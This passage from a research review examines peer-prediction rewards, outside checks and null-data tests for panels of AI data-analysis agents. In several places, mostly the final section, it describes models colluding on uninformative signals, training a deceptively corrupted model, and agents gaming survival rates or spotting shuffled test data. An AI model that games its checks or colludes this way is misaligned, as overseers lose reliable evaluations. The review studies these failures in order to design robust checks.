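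Bisht and colleagues give an example of a correct result that other scientists resisted. In 1982 Dan Shechtman observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which crystallographers considered impossible for a periodic crystal. His colleagues were hostile for several years. He had found a new kind of material, ordered but not periodic, and he won a Nobel Prize 29 years after the observation. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the finding, though that is conjecture. An agreement reward would certainly have given Shechtman nothing while he was the only one reporting it.

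### Paying for surprising agreement

A designer might reply that the reward formula is at fault. Economists and computer scientists have spent two decades on peer prediction, the study of scoring rules that reward honest reports when nobody can check the answers. The plain agreement reward is the simplest of these rules and is called output agreement. A participant scores 1 for matching a randomly chosen peer and 0 otherwise.

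Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed the original peer-prediction method in 2005. It uses each person's report to forecast what a peer will say, and pays according to how good the forecast is. The designer has to know in advance how people's information is correlated. *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction* (2025) describes two ways to avoid this requirement. The designer can ask participants what they expect others to say, or compare their answers over many tasks.

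The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004, uses the first. Each participant gives an answer and predicts how common every answer will be. As Weaver and Prelec (2013) explain in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, each answer then receives the score

score = log(actual frequency / average predicted frequency)

where the average is a geometric mean. Suppose that seven of ten analysts say "supported" and three say "not supported", but that on average they predicted 80% and 20%. Using natural logarithms, "supported" scores log(0.7 / 0.8) = −0.13 and "not supported" scores log(0.3 / 0.2) = +0.41. The minority earns more because its answer was more common than the panel expected.

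This scoring rewards honesty because people treat their own opinion as evidence about other people's. Someone who has exaggerated tax deductions will expect the practice to be more common than others think, so they will expect "yes" to be surprisingly common. The scoring also penalises fashionable answers, because everyone expects them to be popular and they earn a positive score only if they are even more popular than expected.

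Weaver and Prelec tested the rule on people. In one experiment, 133 participants saw 72 names and terms, 24 of them invented, and said which they recognised. Participants who were told that the highest-scoring third would receive $25 each claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than a control group did, but about as many of the real ones. The effect was larger when participants also earned 10 cents for every item they claimed to know.

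For AI analysts, the rule has two weaknesses. It depends on good predictions, and the human finance teams badly underestimated how much their colleagues would disagree. It also has other equilibria, as Weaver and Prelec acknowledge. If every analyst repeats the literature and predicts that everyone else will too, the actual and predicted frequencies are both 100% and the score is log(1) = 0. The full system, which also scores the predictions, is zero-sum, so a panel can't raise its average score by converging on the literature or by returning to the data.

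### The correlated-agreement rule

Shnayder and colleagues prefer rules that ask only for answers, since people are bad at reasoning about probabilities. Their correlated-agreement rule builds on one by Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013). With two possible verdicts and analysts who tend to agree, both work like this:

payment = match on a shared question − match across two different questions

The second term compares one analyst's verdict on one question with the other analyst's verdict on a different question. It measures how often they would match by chance, given how often each says "supported". The analysts must not know in advance which questions the designer will use for which term.

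Applied to the two analysts, the rule gives the following payments. In this table, the literature says "supported" on half of the questions.

| What both analysts do | Agreement | Agreement across different questions | Payment | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the data | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.08 | 70% |
| Always say "supported" | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Repeat the literature | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 60% |

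Analysts who always say "supported" earn the maximum under plain agreement, as the model that answered 0 to every question did, but they earn nothing under correlated agreement. But correlated agreement does not stop analysts from repeating the literature, because the literature gives different answers to different questions. The rule subtracts 0.50 whether the analysts follow the data or copy the literature, so the 8% threshold doesn't change.

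Publication bias would weaken the incentive a little. If the published answer were "supported" on 80% of questions, two copiers' answers to different questions would match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). They would earn 0.32, still four times what honest analysts earn.

A third verdict, such as "inconclusive", could weaken the guarantee of the simpler Dasgupta–Ghosh rule, which holds in full only if seeing one answer makes every other answer less likely from a peer. An analyst who finds a result inconclusive may well think "not supported" more likely from others too, and two analysts could then get a higher reward by reporting the same verdict in both cases. Shnayder and colleagues checked the condition on 325,523 grades that students in online courses gave one another. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none with more. Correlated agreement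 avoids the problem by also rewarding pairs of different answers that tend to occur together.

### A cheap signal that everyone can see

The proofs behind these rules assume that each participant has only one piece of information about each question. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, argue that this is rarely true. Students who grade each other's essays are supposed to judge quality, which takes effort. They can also quickly see how long an essay is and how many grammatical errors it contains. If they all grade by length, they will agree without reading the essays.

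Gao and colleagues prove that no rule based only on participants' reports can guarantee that honesty is the equilibrium with the highest reward, unless the designer knows how the participants' information is distributed. Otherwise, the designer can't tell which signal the reports contain, and a rule that rewards patterns of agreement will reward them equally whether they come from quality or from length. If careful work takes effort and a superficial signal such as length takes none, there are always situations in which every participant gets a higher reward by using the superficial signal. Shnayder and colleagues acknowledge this as a limitation of their model.

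In the game, the literature is the low-effort signal, but analysts may not need a literature to agree. Gao and colleagues point out that participants can turn the description of an item into an arbitrary but shared signal. For example, two copies of a model could say "supported" whenever the question contained an even number of words. They would agree every time, earn 0.50 under correlated agreement, and be right half the time. Training is less likely to produce a rule like this than to push the model toward the published answer, which it already leans toward. But models pick up cues in text that people miss. Bisht and colleagues cite a study in which models reached top scores on questions about chest X-rays without receiving the X-rays.

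According to Gao and colleagues, several experiments found that people reported truthfully under peer prediction, while another found that they colluded on uninformative answers. People in a short experiment may never discover the better-paid strategy, whereas a model in training makes thousands of attempts and receives a reward for each.

Gao and colleagues propose comparing some reports with trusted ones, but they show that combining this with peer prediction makes the checks less effective. Suppose the designer checks a share p of verdicts against the truth and pays 1 for each correct one. Each unchecked verdict earns 1 if it agrees with another analyst's. If everyone else repeats the literature, an analyst who follows the data earns 0.7p + 0.54(1 − p), and one who copies earns 0.6p + (1 − p). Following the data pays more only when p is above 82%.

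Suppose the designer instead pays a fixed amount for unchecked verdicts. The analyst's choice then affects only the pay for checked verdicts, where following the data earns 0.7 and copying earns 0.6. If careful analysis takes no effort, any amount of checking makes following the data the better choice. If the effort is equivalent to losing 0.01 per question, the designer has to check 10% of the verdicts. Gao and colleagues prove the general version of this result for every peer-prediction rule they knew of that needs no advance knowledge of the participants' information.

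### Peer prediction with language models

Researchers have recently begun to apply these rules to language models. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) warn that an earlier method, the consensus game, can lead two models to reinforce each other's false answers. In that game, one model writes answers, another judges them, and both earn more by agreeing. In Chen and colleagues' method, several judges built on different models decide whether each answer is correct, and each judge's reward depends on the other judges' verdicts. The method adjusts how the models respond without fine-tuning them, and they report accuracy more than 10% higher than existing methods on standard question sets.

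Their reward starts from a count of how often two judges give each combination of verdicts:

determinant = (both yes × both no) − (first yes, second no × first no, second yes)

The designer calculates this for two separate batches of questions and multiplies the results. A judge that always says yes earns no reward, because both results are zero. Chen and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, truthful reporting earns a judge the highest reward whatever the other judges do.

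The guarantee fails when judges share a signal that takes little effort to obtain. In the game, the determinant is proportional to 0.29² − 0.21² = 0.04 when both analysts follow the data and to 0.5² = 0.25 when both repeat the literature. Multiplying the determinants from two batches squares the ratio, so the reward for copying is about 39 times the reward for honesty. Chen and colleagues keep each model close to its initial behaviour, which would protect honest judges but also preserve any habit of deferring to the literature.

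Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, went further and trained a model's weights on a peer-prediction reward. Their method uses a separate language model, called the expert, to predict one participant's answer with and without seeing another's:

score = log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

The source receives a higher reward when its answer helps the expert predict the target's answer. The answers were long pieces of reasoning, so one could help predict another without matching it word for word.

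Qiu and colleagues made an 8-billion-parameter Llama model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then scored answers from four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, and trained the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones. It recovered most of its lost accuracy. The expert used in the scoring had only 135 million parameters, but the result was better than when a 7-billion-parameter model judged the answers directly.

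This is the most encouraging evidence that a reward without known answers can favour the truth. But the training used a fixed set of scored answers, so the model could not discover new ways to raise its score. Also, three of the four copies that supplied the answers were honest. When Qiu and colleagues varied the number of deceptive participants, an expert with 7 billion parameters gave the deceptive ones higher scores once they made up half the group. A much smaller expert sometimes still favoured the honest minority. The researchers' theorems do not cover participants who deceive together.

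The scores were also only loosely related to whether individual answers were correct.

| Size of the expert or judge (parameters) | Correlation of peer-prediction score with correctness | Correlation of direct judgement with correctness |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues note that correlations between a continuous score and a right-or-wrong outcome tend to be low. Averages over whole subjects correlated more strongly in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but the correlation was 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. Nobody has tested the method on data analysis, where careful reasoning and background knowledge both matter.

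Small experts worked best against deception, but they may be a poor choice for stopping agents from settling on a fashionable result. The table gives the expected score in bits when the expert has learned only how the two analysts in the game behave, and when it also knows the literature.

| What both analysts do | Expert doesn't know the literature | Expert knows the literature |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the data | 0.02 | 0.02 |
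| Repeat the literature | 1.00 | 0.00 |

If the expert hasn't learned the published answers, a verdict copied from them is extremely informative, because it reveals exactly what the other analyst will say. An expert that has learned them could have predicted the copied verdict anyway, so the copying earns no reward. A designer worried about fashionable results should therefore want an expert that has learned the literature, and a very small model has probably learned less of it. Even with such an expert, the rule would not correct a panel that had already converged. If every other analyst repeats the literature, the expert can already predict their verdicts, so an analyst who goes back to the data also earns no reward.

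## Which outside checks would expose a wrong consensus?

A panel's votes cannot reveal an error that all its members share, so the designer needs information from outside the panel. Having a reviewer read each finished report and reject the faulty ones may not be enough, because reviewers can approve opposite conclusions from the same data, as happened in an experiment with opposing personas.

### What reviewers of finished reports miss

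In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou had agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 study four disputed questions, including whether immigration affects support for the welfare state and whether coffee affects health. They wrote two short personas with opposing beliefs for each question and ran 20 agents with each persona. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and asked none for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten specifications in each of ten rounds, could see all its earlier results, and then chose one of the hundred specifications to report.

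The opposing personas reached different conclusions on all four questions. On immigration, the average estimates of the pro- and anti-immigration agents differed by 0.020, or 72% of the gap between human teams with opposing views. The two groups' estimates were almost the same in the first round, but the gap grew as the agents searched and again when they chose what to report. For example, two agents found nearly the same negative association early on. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence that immigration reduces support for welfare, while the pro-immigration agent suspected that differences between countries explained it and decided to adjust for them.

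By contrast, personas that only expressed a belief had a modest effect in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*. The long search here may explain the difference, since beliefs hardly mattered in its first round either.

A different model, GPT-5.4, then reviewed a summary of each reported analysis and passed 137 of the 160. Three people with doctoral-level training in statistics also rated each of 40 analyses. A majority of the raters passed 31, although they agreed only weakly. The AI reviewer's pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas, so a panel of agents that all had the same persona, whichever it was, could have reached a consensus that passed review. Many of the analyses were probably defensible individually. The bias lay in which of the hundred each agent chose to report, and a reviewer who sees only one analysis can't detect that.

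### Data with known answers

A designer can test the panel with questions whose answers she already knows. She can simulate a dataset and plant an effect in it, or take real data and shuffle one column so that only chance can link it to the others. If the panel agrees that shuffled vitamin D readings predict depression, the consensus is false.

Miao and colleagues ran this test on the immigration question. They shuffled six measures of immigration among about 107 combinations of country and survey wave and left everything else unchanged, so no real effect remained. The opposing personas' estimates still differed by 0.008, two fifths of the gap on the real data.

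They shuffled the figures between whole countries, which makes the test stricter. People in the same country resemble one another, and an analyst who treats them as unrelated will find significant effects of immigration too often. Shuffling the figures separately for each respondent would have hidden that mistake.

*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) turns the idea into a general procedure for yes-or-no questions. The user runs an agent on data without the signal to see how often it answers yes, and compares this with its answers on the real data. The user also makes changes that should not affect the answer. One tests whether the agent relies on the meaning of variable names, which could expose analysts that recall a published result instead of analysing the data. Another opens the question with a claim that the answer is yes.

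Several other projects use known answers or null models to test AI systems on scientific data. *DISCERN* (2026) plants artifacts in real scientific data through controlled changes and evaluates eight models. *When AI Does Science* (2025) tests radiation biology claims by KOSMOS, an AI scientist, against null models chosen for each claim. *Fisher-R1* (2026) uses a benchmark of real datasets whose answer key comes from the standard reference analysis, and reports that current agents can make subtle errors even on well-defined tests. This kind of key is a weaker check than a planted effect, because the reference analysis may contain the same mistake the panel made.

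Shuffling can also miss a shared error. When the designer shuffles vitamin D across the whole survey, she removes both any real effect and the false association that time outdoors creates, so a panel that always forgets to adjust for time outdoors would pass the test. She could instead shuffle vitamin D only among people who spend similar amounts of time outdoors. The false association would remain, and a panel that forgot the adjustment would report it. She can do this only if she has thought of the confounder and has data on it.

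Gao and Xiao report such a test on Paper H, their label for one of the ten published studies their agents re-examined. Paper H relied on random assignment, so the agents redrew the assignment many times with no effect built in and applied the study's own specification. The average estimate should have been zero, but it was about four fifths of the published one. The specification had not adjusted for a difference between the groups that existed before the treatment. Once the agents adjusted for it, the placebo average went to zero and the study's estimate fell by about 40%. Analysts who all used the original specification would have agreed on the inflated figure.

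### Discounting the panel's votes

A designer can also use known answers to work out how reliable a panel's agreement is. Suppose she mixes 200 test datasets into the ordinary work of nine analysts. She plants a real effect in 100 of the datasets and shuffles the other 100.

| | Planted effect | Shuffled data |
|---|---|---|
| Individual verdicts of "supported" | 720 of 900 | 180 of 900 |
| Datasets on which all nine say "supported" | 70 of 100 | 10 of 100 |

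A single analyst is four times as likely to say "supported" when the effect is real (80% against 20%). If the analysts' errors were independent, nine such verdicts would multiply the odds that an effect is real by 4⁹, or about 262,000. The test datasets give the actual figure:

weight of a unanimous verdict = 70% / 10% = 7

The number of independent votes that would carry the same weight is

log 7 / log 4 ≈ 1.4

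Suppose one in five of the hypotheses the panel ordinarily judges is true, so the odds are 0.25 before anyone votes. A unanimous verdict multiplies those odds by 7, to 1.75, which is a probability of 64%. If the designer had assumed independence, she would have put the probability above 99.99%.

The estimate depends heavily on the ten failures in 100 shuffled datasets. The true rate of unanimous false verdicts could plausibly be from 5% to 18%, which would put the probability between about 50% and 78%. The designer would also need a separate weight for each possible split of the votes.

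More seriously, the weight applies only to questions that resemble the test datasets. *Are LLMs Ready for Scientific Discovery?* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 6,000 synthetic problems and 527 based on real data. The models described data well but did much worse when they had to choose assumptions or reason about mechanisms. More advanced models were better at finding the relevant variables but still had trouble choosing a suitable procedure. A designer who plants simple effects in tidy data would therefore probably overestimate how much weight the panel's votes deserve on hard questions.

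No published study appears to have used shuffled datasets to measure how often a whole panel of AI analysts fails together. The experiment would be fairly easy to run, since the designer can create as many of these datasets as she likes.

### New data and new experiments

Testing the analysts on questions with known answers exposes their faults, but not chance patterns in the data they share. Identifying those patterns requires data the panel has not seen.

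Suppose a panel makes no mistakes of method and tests 1,000 hypotheses, 200 of them true. It detects 80% of the true effects and, by chance, finds a significant result for 5% of the false ones. The designer then repeats each positive test on a new sample and keeps the claims that again show a significant effect in the same direction.

| | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses tested | 200 | 800 |
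| Confirmed in the first sample | 160 | 40 |
| Confirmed again in a new sample | 128 | 1 |

After the first sample, one in five confirmed claims is false, no matter how many analysts are on the panel. After the second, fewer than one in a hundred is false, but the new sample also fails to confirm 32 true effects.

Data that the designer held back from the same survey would work as an outside check, provided that no agent has had access to them. But they come from the same questionnaire and recruitment method, and a new wave of the survey often would too. If the questionnaire counts tiredness from physical illness as depression, every wave that uses it will repeat the error.

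Hullman warns against treating replication as proof. She cites simulations in which a false effect replicated at a high rate because measurement error was much larger than sampling error. In her own calculations, which used a model fitted to psychology studies, a replication helped a reviewer judge how strong a study's signal was relative to its noise, but added nothing to what the reviewer already knew about whether the effect's direction was correct.

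To rule out time outdoors as the explanation for the link between vitamin D and depression, researchers have to change people's vitamin D without changing how long they spend outside. A randomised trial assigns people at random to a supplement or a placebo, so the groups should differ in vitamin D but not systematically in anything else. A trial would also separate the effect of vitamin D on depression from the effect of depression on vitamin D.

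Fa and Culjak argue that further analysis of old data cannot verify a claim, so claims made by agents in the empirical sciences should count as hypotheses until experiments have tested them. In the meantime, they want every such claim to come with the best available attempt to refute it. Agents can now produce both analyses and attempted refutations with very little effort, so researchers have little excuse for leaving the refutations out.

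They cite POPPER, a system Huang and colleagues published in 2025, as evidence that agents can do part of this work. It designs a series of tests that a hypothesis could fail and combines the results using e-values. An e-value measures evidence against there being no effect, and averages at most 1 if there is none. POPPER can multiply the e-values from successive tests, and if there is no effect, the product will exceed 20 at most 5% of the time. Its judgements were comparable to those of bioinformaticians with doctorates, and it took far less time. But POPPER works on existing databases. In one case, it found a significant association in a type of white blood cell and wrongly concluded that a gene had a regulatory role.

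Fa and Culjak's argument is strong for claims about causes in biology, where experiments are often possible. They expect the problem there to be temporary, because agents are beginning to control automated laboratories. Their argument is much harder to apply to immigration and welfare, or to a futures market, since nobody can assign countries their immigrants at random. The analysis of an experiment can also be wrong, as it was in Paper H, so the other checks are still needed even with random assignment.

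### Running code and correcting labels

Researchers who train models on majority votes have tried forms of outside information that are easier to get. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) check answers to mathematics problems by running code. A second language model turns the reasoning behind each answer into a short program. If the program's output matches the answer, that answer's vote counts for more.

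Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer and three give the right one. If only the right answers pass the check and a verified vote counts double, the right answer wins by six votes to five, and the three correct attempts get the reward.

*TRUER* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a corrector on a small set of questions with known answers. One experiment used 130 questions for this and trained the main model on another 370 without using their answers. The corrector's training emphasises questions on which the majority was wrong or a minority was right, after which it stays frozen. While the main model trains, the corrector scores the most common answer from 0 to 9 and accepts it if the score is at least 5. If it rejects that answer, it checks the second most common one, and if it accepts neither, no answer earns a reward.

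The table gives accuracy after training on plain majority votes and after training with each check. AIME 2024 has only 30 competition problems, so its percentages are rough.

| Check | Model trained | Questions | Majority vote | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 15.8% | 20.8% |
| Running code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 73.0% | 74.6% |
| Running code | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 13.3% | 17.1% |
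| Corrector with 4 billion parameters | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH-500 | 69.6% | 70.5% |
| Corrector with 1.7 billion parameters | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 21.5% |
| Corrector with 4 billion parameters | Qwen3-1.7B | AIME 2024 | 20.2% | 24.8% |

Both checks helped consistently. The corrector raised accuracy in all nine combinations of model, corrector and question set that Shen and colleagues tried, and training with the 4-billion-parameter corrector in the last row worked about as well as training on correct answers. In a closer analysis of 92,160 responses, the corrector reduced wrongly rewarded answers by 73%, but it also withheld rewards from more correct ones. On one set of responses, it still accepted 18% of the wrong answers, down from 52% before its training.

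*What If Consensus Lies?* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that uses no outside information. It rewards the most common answer only if that answer has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. This raised one model's average accuracy from 41.6% to 49.3%, mostly because plain majority voting had collapsed on one of the five sets of questions. The method works when wrong answers are scattered, but a strong wrong majority would always pass. With ten analysts and two possible verdicts, even a 6–4 vote meets both conditions, so the rule would withhold a reward only after a tie.

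Running code would also do less for data analysis than it does for mathematics. It can catch invented results by checking that an analyst's program produces the reported estimate of −0.04, but it can't show that the program should have adjusted for time outdoors. A corrector might learn to notice such omissions if the designer trained it on planted and shuffled datasets, but it would then detect only the kinds of mistake she had thought to include. If only two verdicts are possible, the corrector would also have great power over the outcome, because rejecting one verdict leaves only the other.

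### Listing the choices instead of counting votes

If only one analyst remembers to adjust for time outdoors, the others will outvote that analyst. Gao and Xiao avoid this by listing the possible choices and running them in combination, so each choice counts even if few analysts would have made it.

Their framework divides the work among several agents:

1. One agent reproduces the published estimate.
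2. A second lists the forks, using the paper, its data and its code.
3. A third rates every option as valid, questionable or invalid, and decides how to test for significance before anyone has seen an estimate.
4. A fourth writes a program that runs the chosen combinations.
5. A fifth checks the program, and no one may use the results until serious faults are fixed.

Across ten published studies, the listing agent proposed 1,857 options. The third agent rated 952 as valid, 624 as questionable and 281 as invalid. Running every combination would have been impossible, so each grid crossed the valid options at the four to eight most important forks and added some questionable ones. The ten grids produced 1,755 estimates, at a median cost of 56 dollars per study. The program checks found five faults serious enough to make results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major ones.

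Gao and Xiao then calculate the share of specifications that keep the published result's direction and the share that also keep its statistical significance, which they call the survival rate. The table shows six of the ten studies.

| Study | Kept the direction | Survived | Main finding of the reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, first outcome | 99% | 78% | The result is robust |
| F, main result | 100% | 67% | It survives whenever the authors' preferred form of the treatment variable is used |
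| J | 93% | 47% | Nearly all surviving specifications also find an "effect" before the treatment |
| A | 100% | 30% | The effect is real in direction but about half as large |
| E | 22% | 0% | The published sign depends on using already-treated groups for comparison |
| H | 77% | 0% | No specification passes a test based on the random assignment |

Study J shows why the survival rate should not be treated as a vote. Of its 91 surviving specifications, 90 failed a placebo test because they found an effect on outcomes measured before the treatment could have caused one. The one design that did well on that test gave an estimate close to zero. A panel drawn from the 91 would have agreed unanimously on an answer that was probably wrong.

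The framework also shows which fork matters most, so readers know which choice to debate. For each fork, Gao and Xiao compare the survival rates of its options and call the difference between the highest and lowest the fork's invalidation rate. In study A, the result survived in 58% of the specifications that used the published definition of the outcome and in 2% of those that used another definition, so that fork's invalidation rate is 56 percentage points.

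But the map contains only the forks that some agent proposed. Suppose the vitamin D analysis has three forks with two options each: whether to use survey weights, how to measure depression, and whether to adjust for time outdoors. Suppose also that the association is significant in every specification that doesn't adjust for time outdoors and in none that does.

| Forks on the list | Specifications | Specifications that survive | Survival rate |
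|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, depression measure, time outdoors | 8 | 4 | 50% |
| Weights, depression measure | 4 | 4 | 100% |

If nobody lists time outdoors, the specifications that would have refuted the claim are never run, and a fragile result looks perfectly robust. Gao and Xiao found such an omission when they repeated all ten assessments with GPT-5.6 Sol. On one study, the model never proposed a control for differing trends, and it found a survival rate of 46% where the first assessment had found 10%. They recommend combining lists from several models, which should help as long as the models don't all overlook the same analytic choice.

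The two assessments agreed on the overall verdict for six of the ten studies. Three of the four disagreements concerned the choice of significance test. For Paper H, GPT-5.6 Sol chose a different test and found a survival rate of 38% instead of zero. So the agent that screens the forks can determine the answer, and its judgement needs checking too. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that ten studies are too few to estimate how often the framework raises false alarms. They want to calibrate it on null results, analyses with deliberate flaws and findings known to be robust.

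### How unusual is a reported result?

Miao and colleagues use a similar map to judge individual claims. A p-value concerns other samples that researchers might have drawn, with the analysis fixed. Their m-value concerns other analyses that researchers might have run, with the data fixed. It is the probability that an analysis path gives a result at least as extreme as the reported one:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses at or below the claim, share at or above it)

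To estimate it for the immigration question, they ran 20 agents with each of three personas, one favourable to immigration, one opposed and one neutral. They recorded all of the roughly 6,000 specifications the agents tried and kept the 4,392 that passed an AI review. The collection cost about 100 dollars. One human analysis had reported a test statistic of −12.2, which is highly significant by ordinary standards. Its m-value was 0.03, which means only about 66 of the 4,392 specifications gave a result that low or lower.

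The middle 95% of the specifications had test statistics between −5.3 and +2.9, so the same data could support a significant effect in either direction. Of 897 analyses by human teams, 13.5% had m-values below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if the teams had drawn at random from the same specifications. Among statistically significant results, the share was 40% for the human teams and 16.7% for the agents.

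Miao and colleagues consider this consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. That may be right, but the teams could also have used sound methods that agents rarely choose. About a fifth of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that never appeared in the agents' collection. Rebuilding the collection with GPT-5.4 gave very similar m-values, but both AI models may leave out the same methods.

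This limits what a low m-value can mean. Suppose 98 of 100 analyses ignore time outdoors and find estimates between −0.06 and −0.02, while two adjust for it and find 0.00 and +0.01. The estimate of 0.00 has an m-value of 2 × 2/100 = 0.04, so it looks suspicious even though it may come from the only sound kind of analysis in the collection. An estimate near the median would have an m-value close to 1. The m-value is useful for asking why a result is unusual, but rewarding high m-values would be another way to reward agreement.

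### Would the checks survive training?

A check that works on today's agents may fail once training rewards agents for passing it. Hullman makes this argument about AI systems that review scientific papers. She examined 23 papers that link signs a machine can detect, such as reproducible code or results that hold across many specifications, to the quality of research. When somebody cares about quality but rewards a sign of it, people put more effort into the sign and less into whatever it leaves out. She doubts that anyone can build an AI reviewer that authors cannot game.

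Hullman distinguishes two uses of such signs. Rejecting a paper because its code doesn't reproduce its results is reasonable, since reproducibility is necessary, though it proves little. Ranking papers by how well their results hold up across specifications is much riskier, because it assumes a link with truth that nobody has established. Leaving the final decision to people doesn't solve this, since reviewers short of time tend to rely on whatever the system highlights. She asks developers to state what each sign is supposed to show, when it would fail and how authors might adapt to it.

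The survival rate would be easy to exploit. In the vitamin D example, the claim fails in the half of the specifications that adjust for time outdoors and survives in the other half. An agent rewarded for a high survival rate could replace that fork with a choice between adjusting for time outdoors, income, education or nothing. All four look reasonable, but only a quarter of the specifications would now include the damaging adjustment, so the survival rate would rise from 50% to 75%. Gao and Xiao's division of labour offers some protection, as long as the agents that list and screen the forks are not rewarded when the claim survives.

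Shuffled data would keep working only while agents can't recognise them. Vitamin D levels normally rise in summer, and shuffling them destroys that pattern. An agent in training could learn to check for the pattern, answer "not supported" when it is missing, and behave as before on real data. The designer could shuffle within seasons, keep the test datasets secret and replace them often. She could also use them only to audit the panel, so that training never rewards agents for spotting them. Simulated data have a similar weakness, because agents can learn the patterns typical of the simulator.

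Correctors and verifiers are language models, and a model in training can learn to exploit their mistakes just as it can those of a frozen panel. An interpreter is harder to exploit, but in Liao and colleagues' method a language model still writes the program that the interpreter runs. Shen and colleagues found that their corrector remained useful throughout training, which is encouraging, but there are fewer ways to be plausibly wrong in mathematics than in data analysis.

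New data are the hardest check to game, because an agent can't search for a lucky specification in a sample that nobody has collected yet, but it can still choose what to claim. If the designer rewards claims that hold up in the next wave of the survey, the agent will do well by proposing confounded associations, which recur in every wave, or facts that everyone already knows. A randomised trial would expose the confounded claims but confirm the obvious ones, so the designer would still have to judge whether a question was worth asking.
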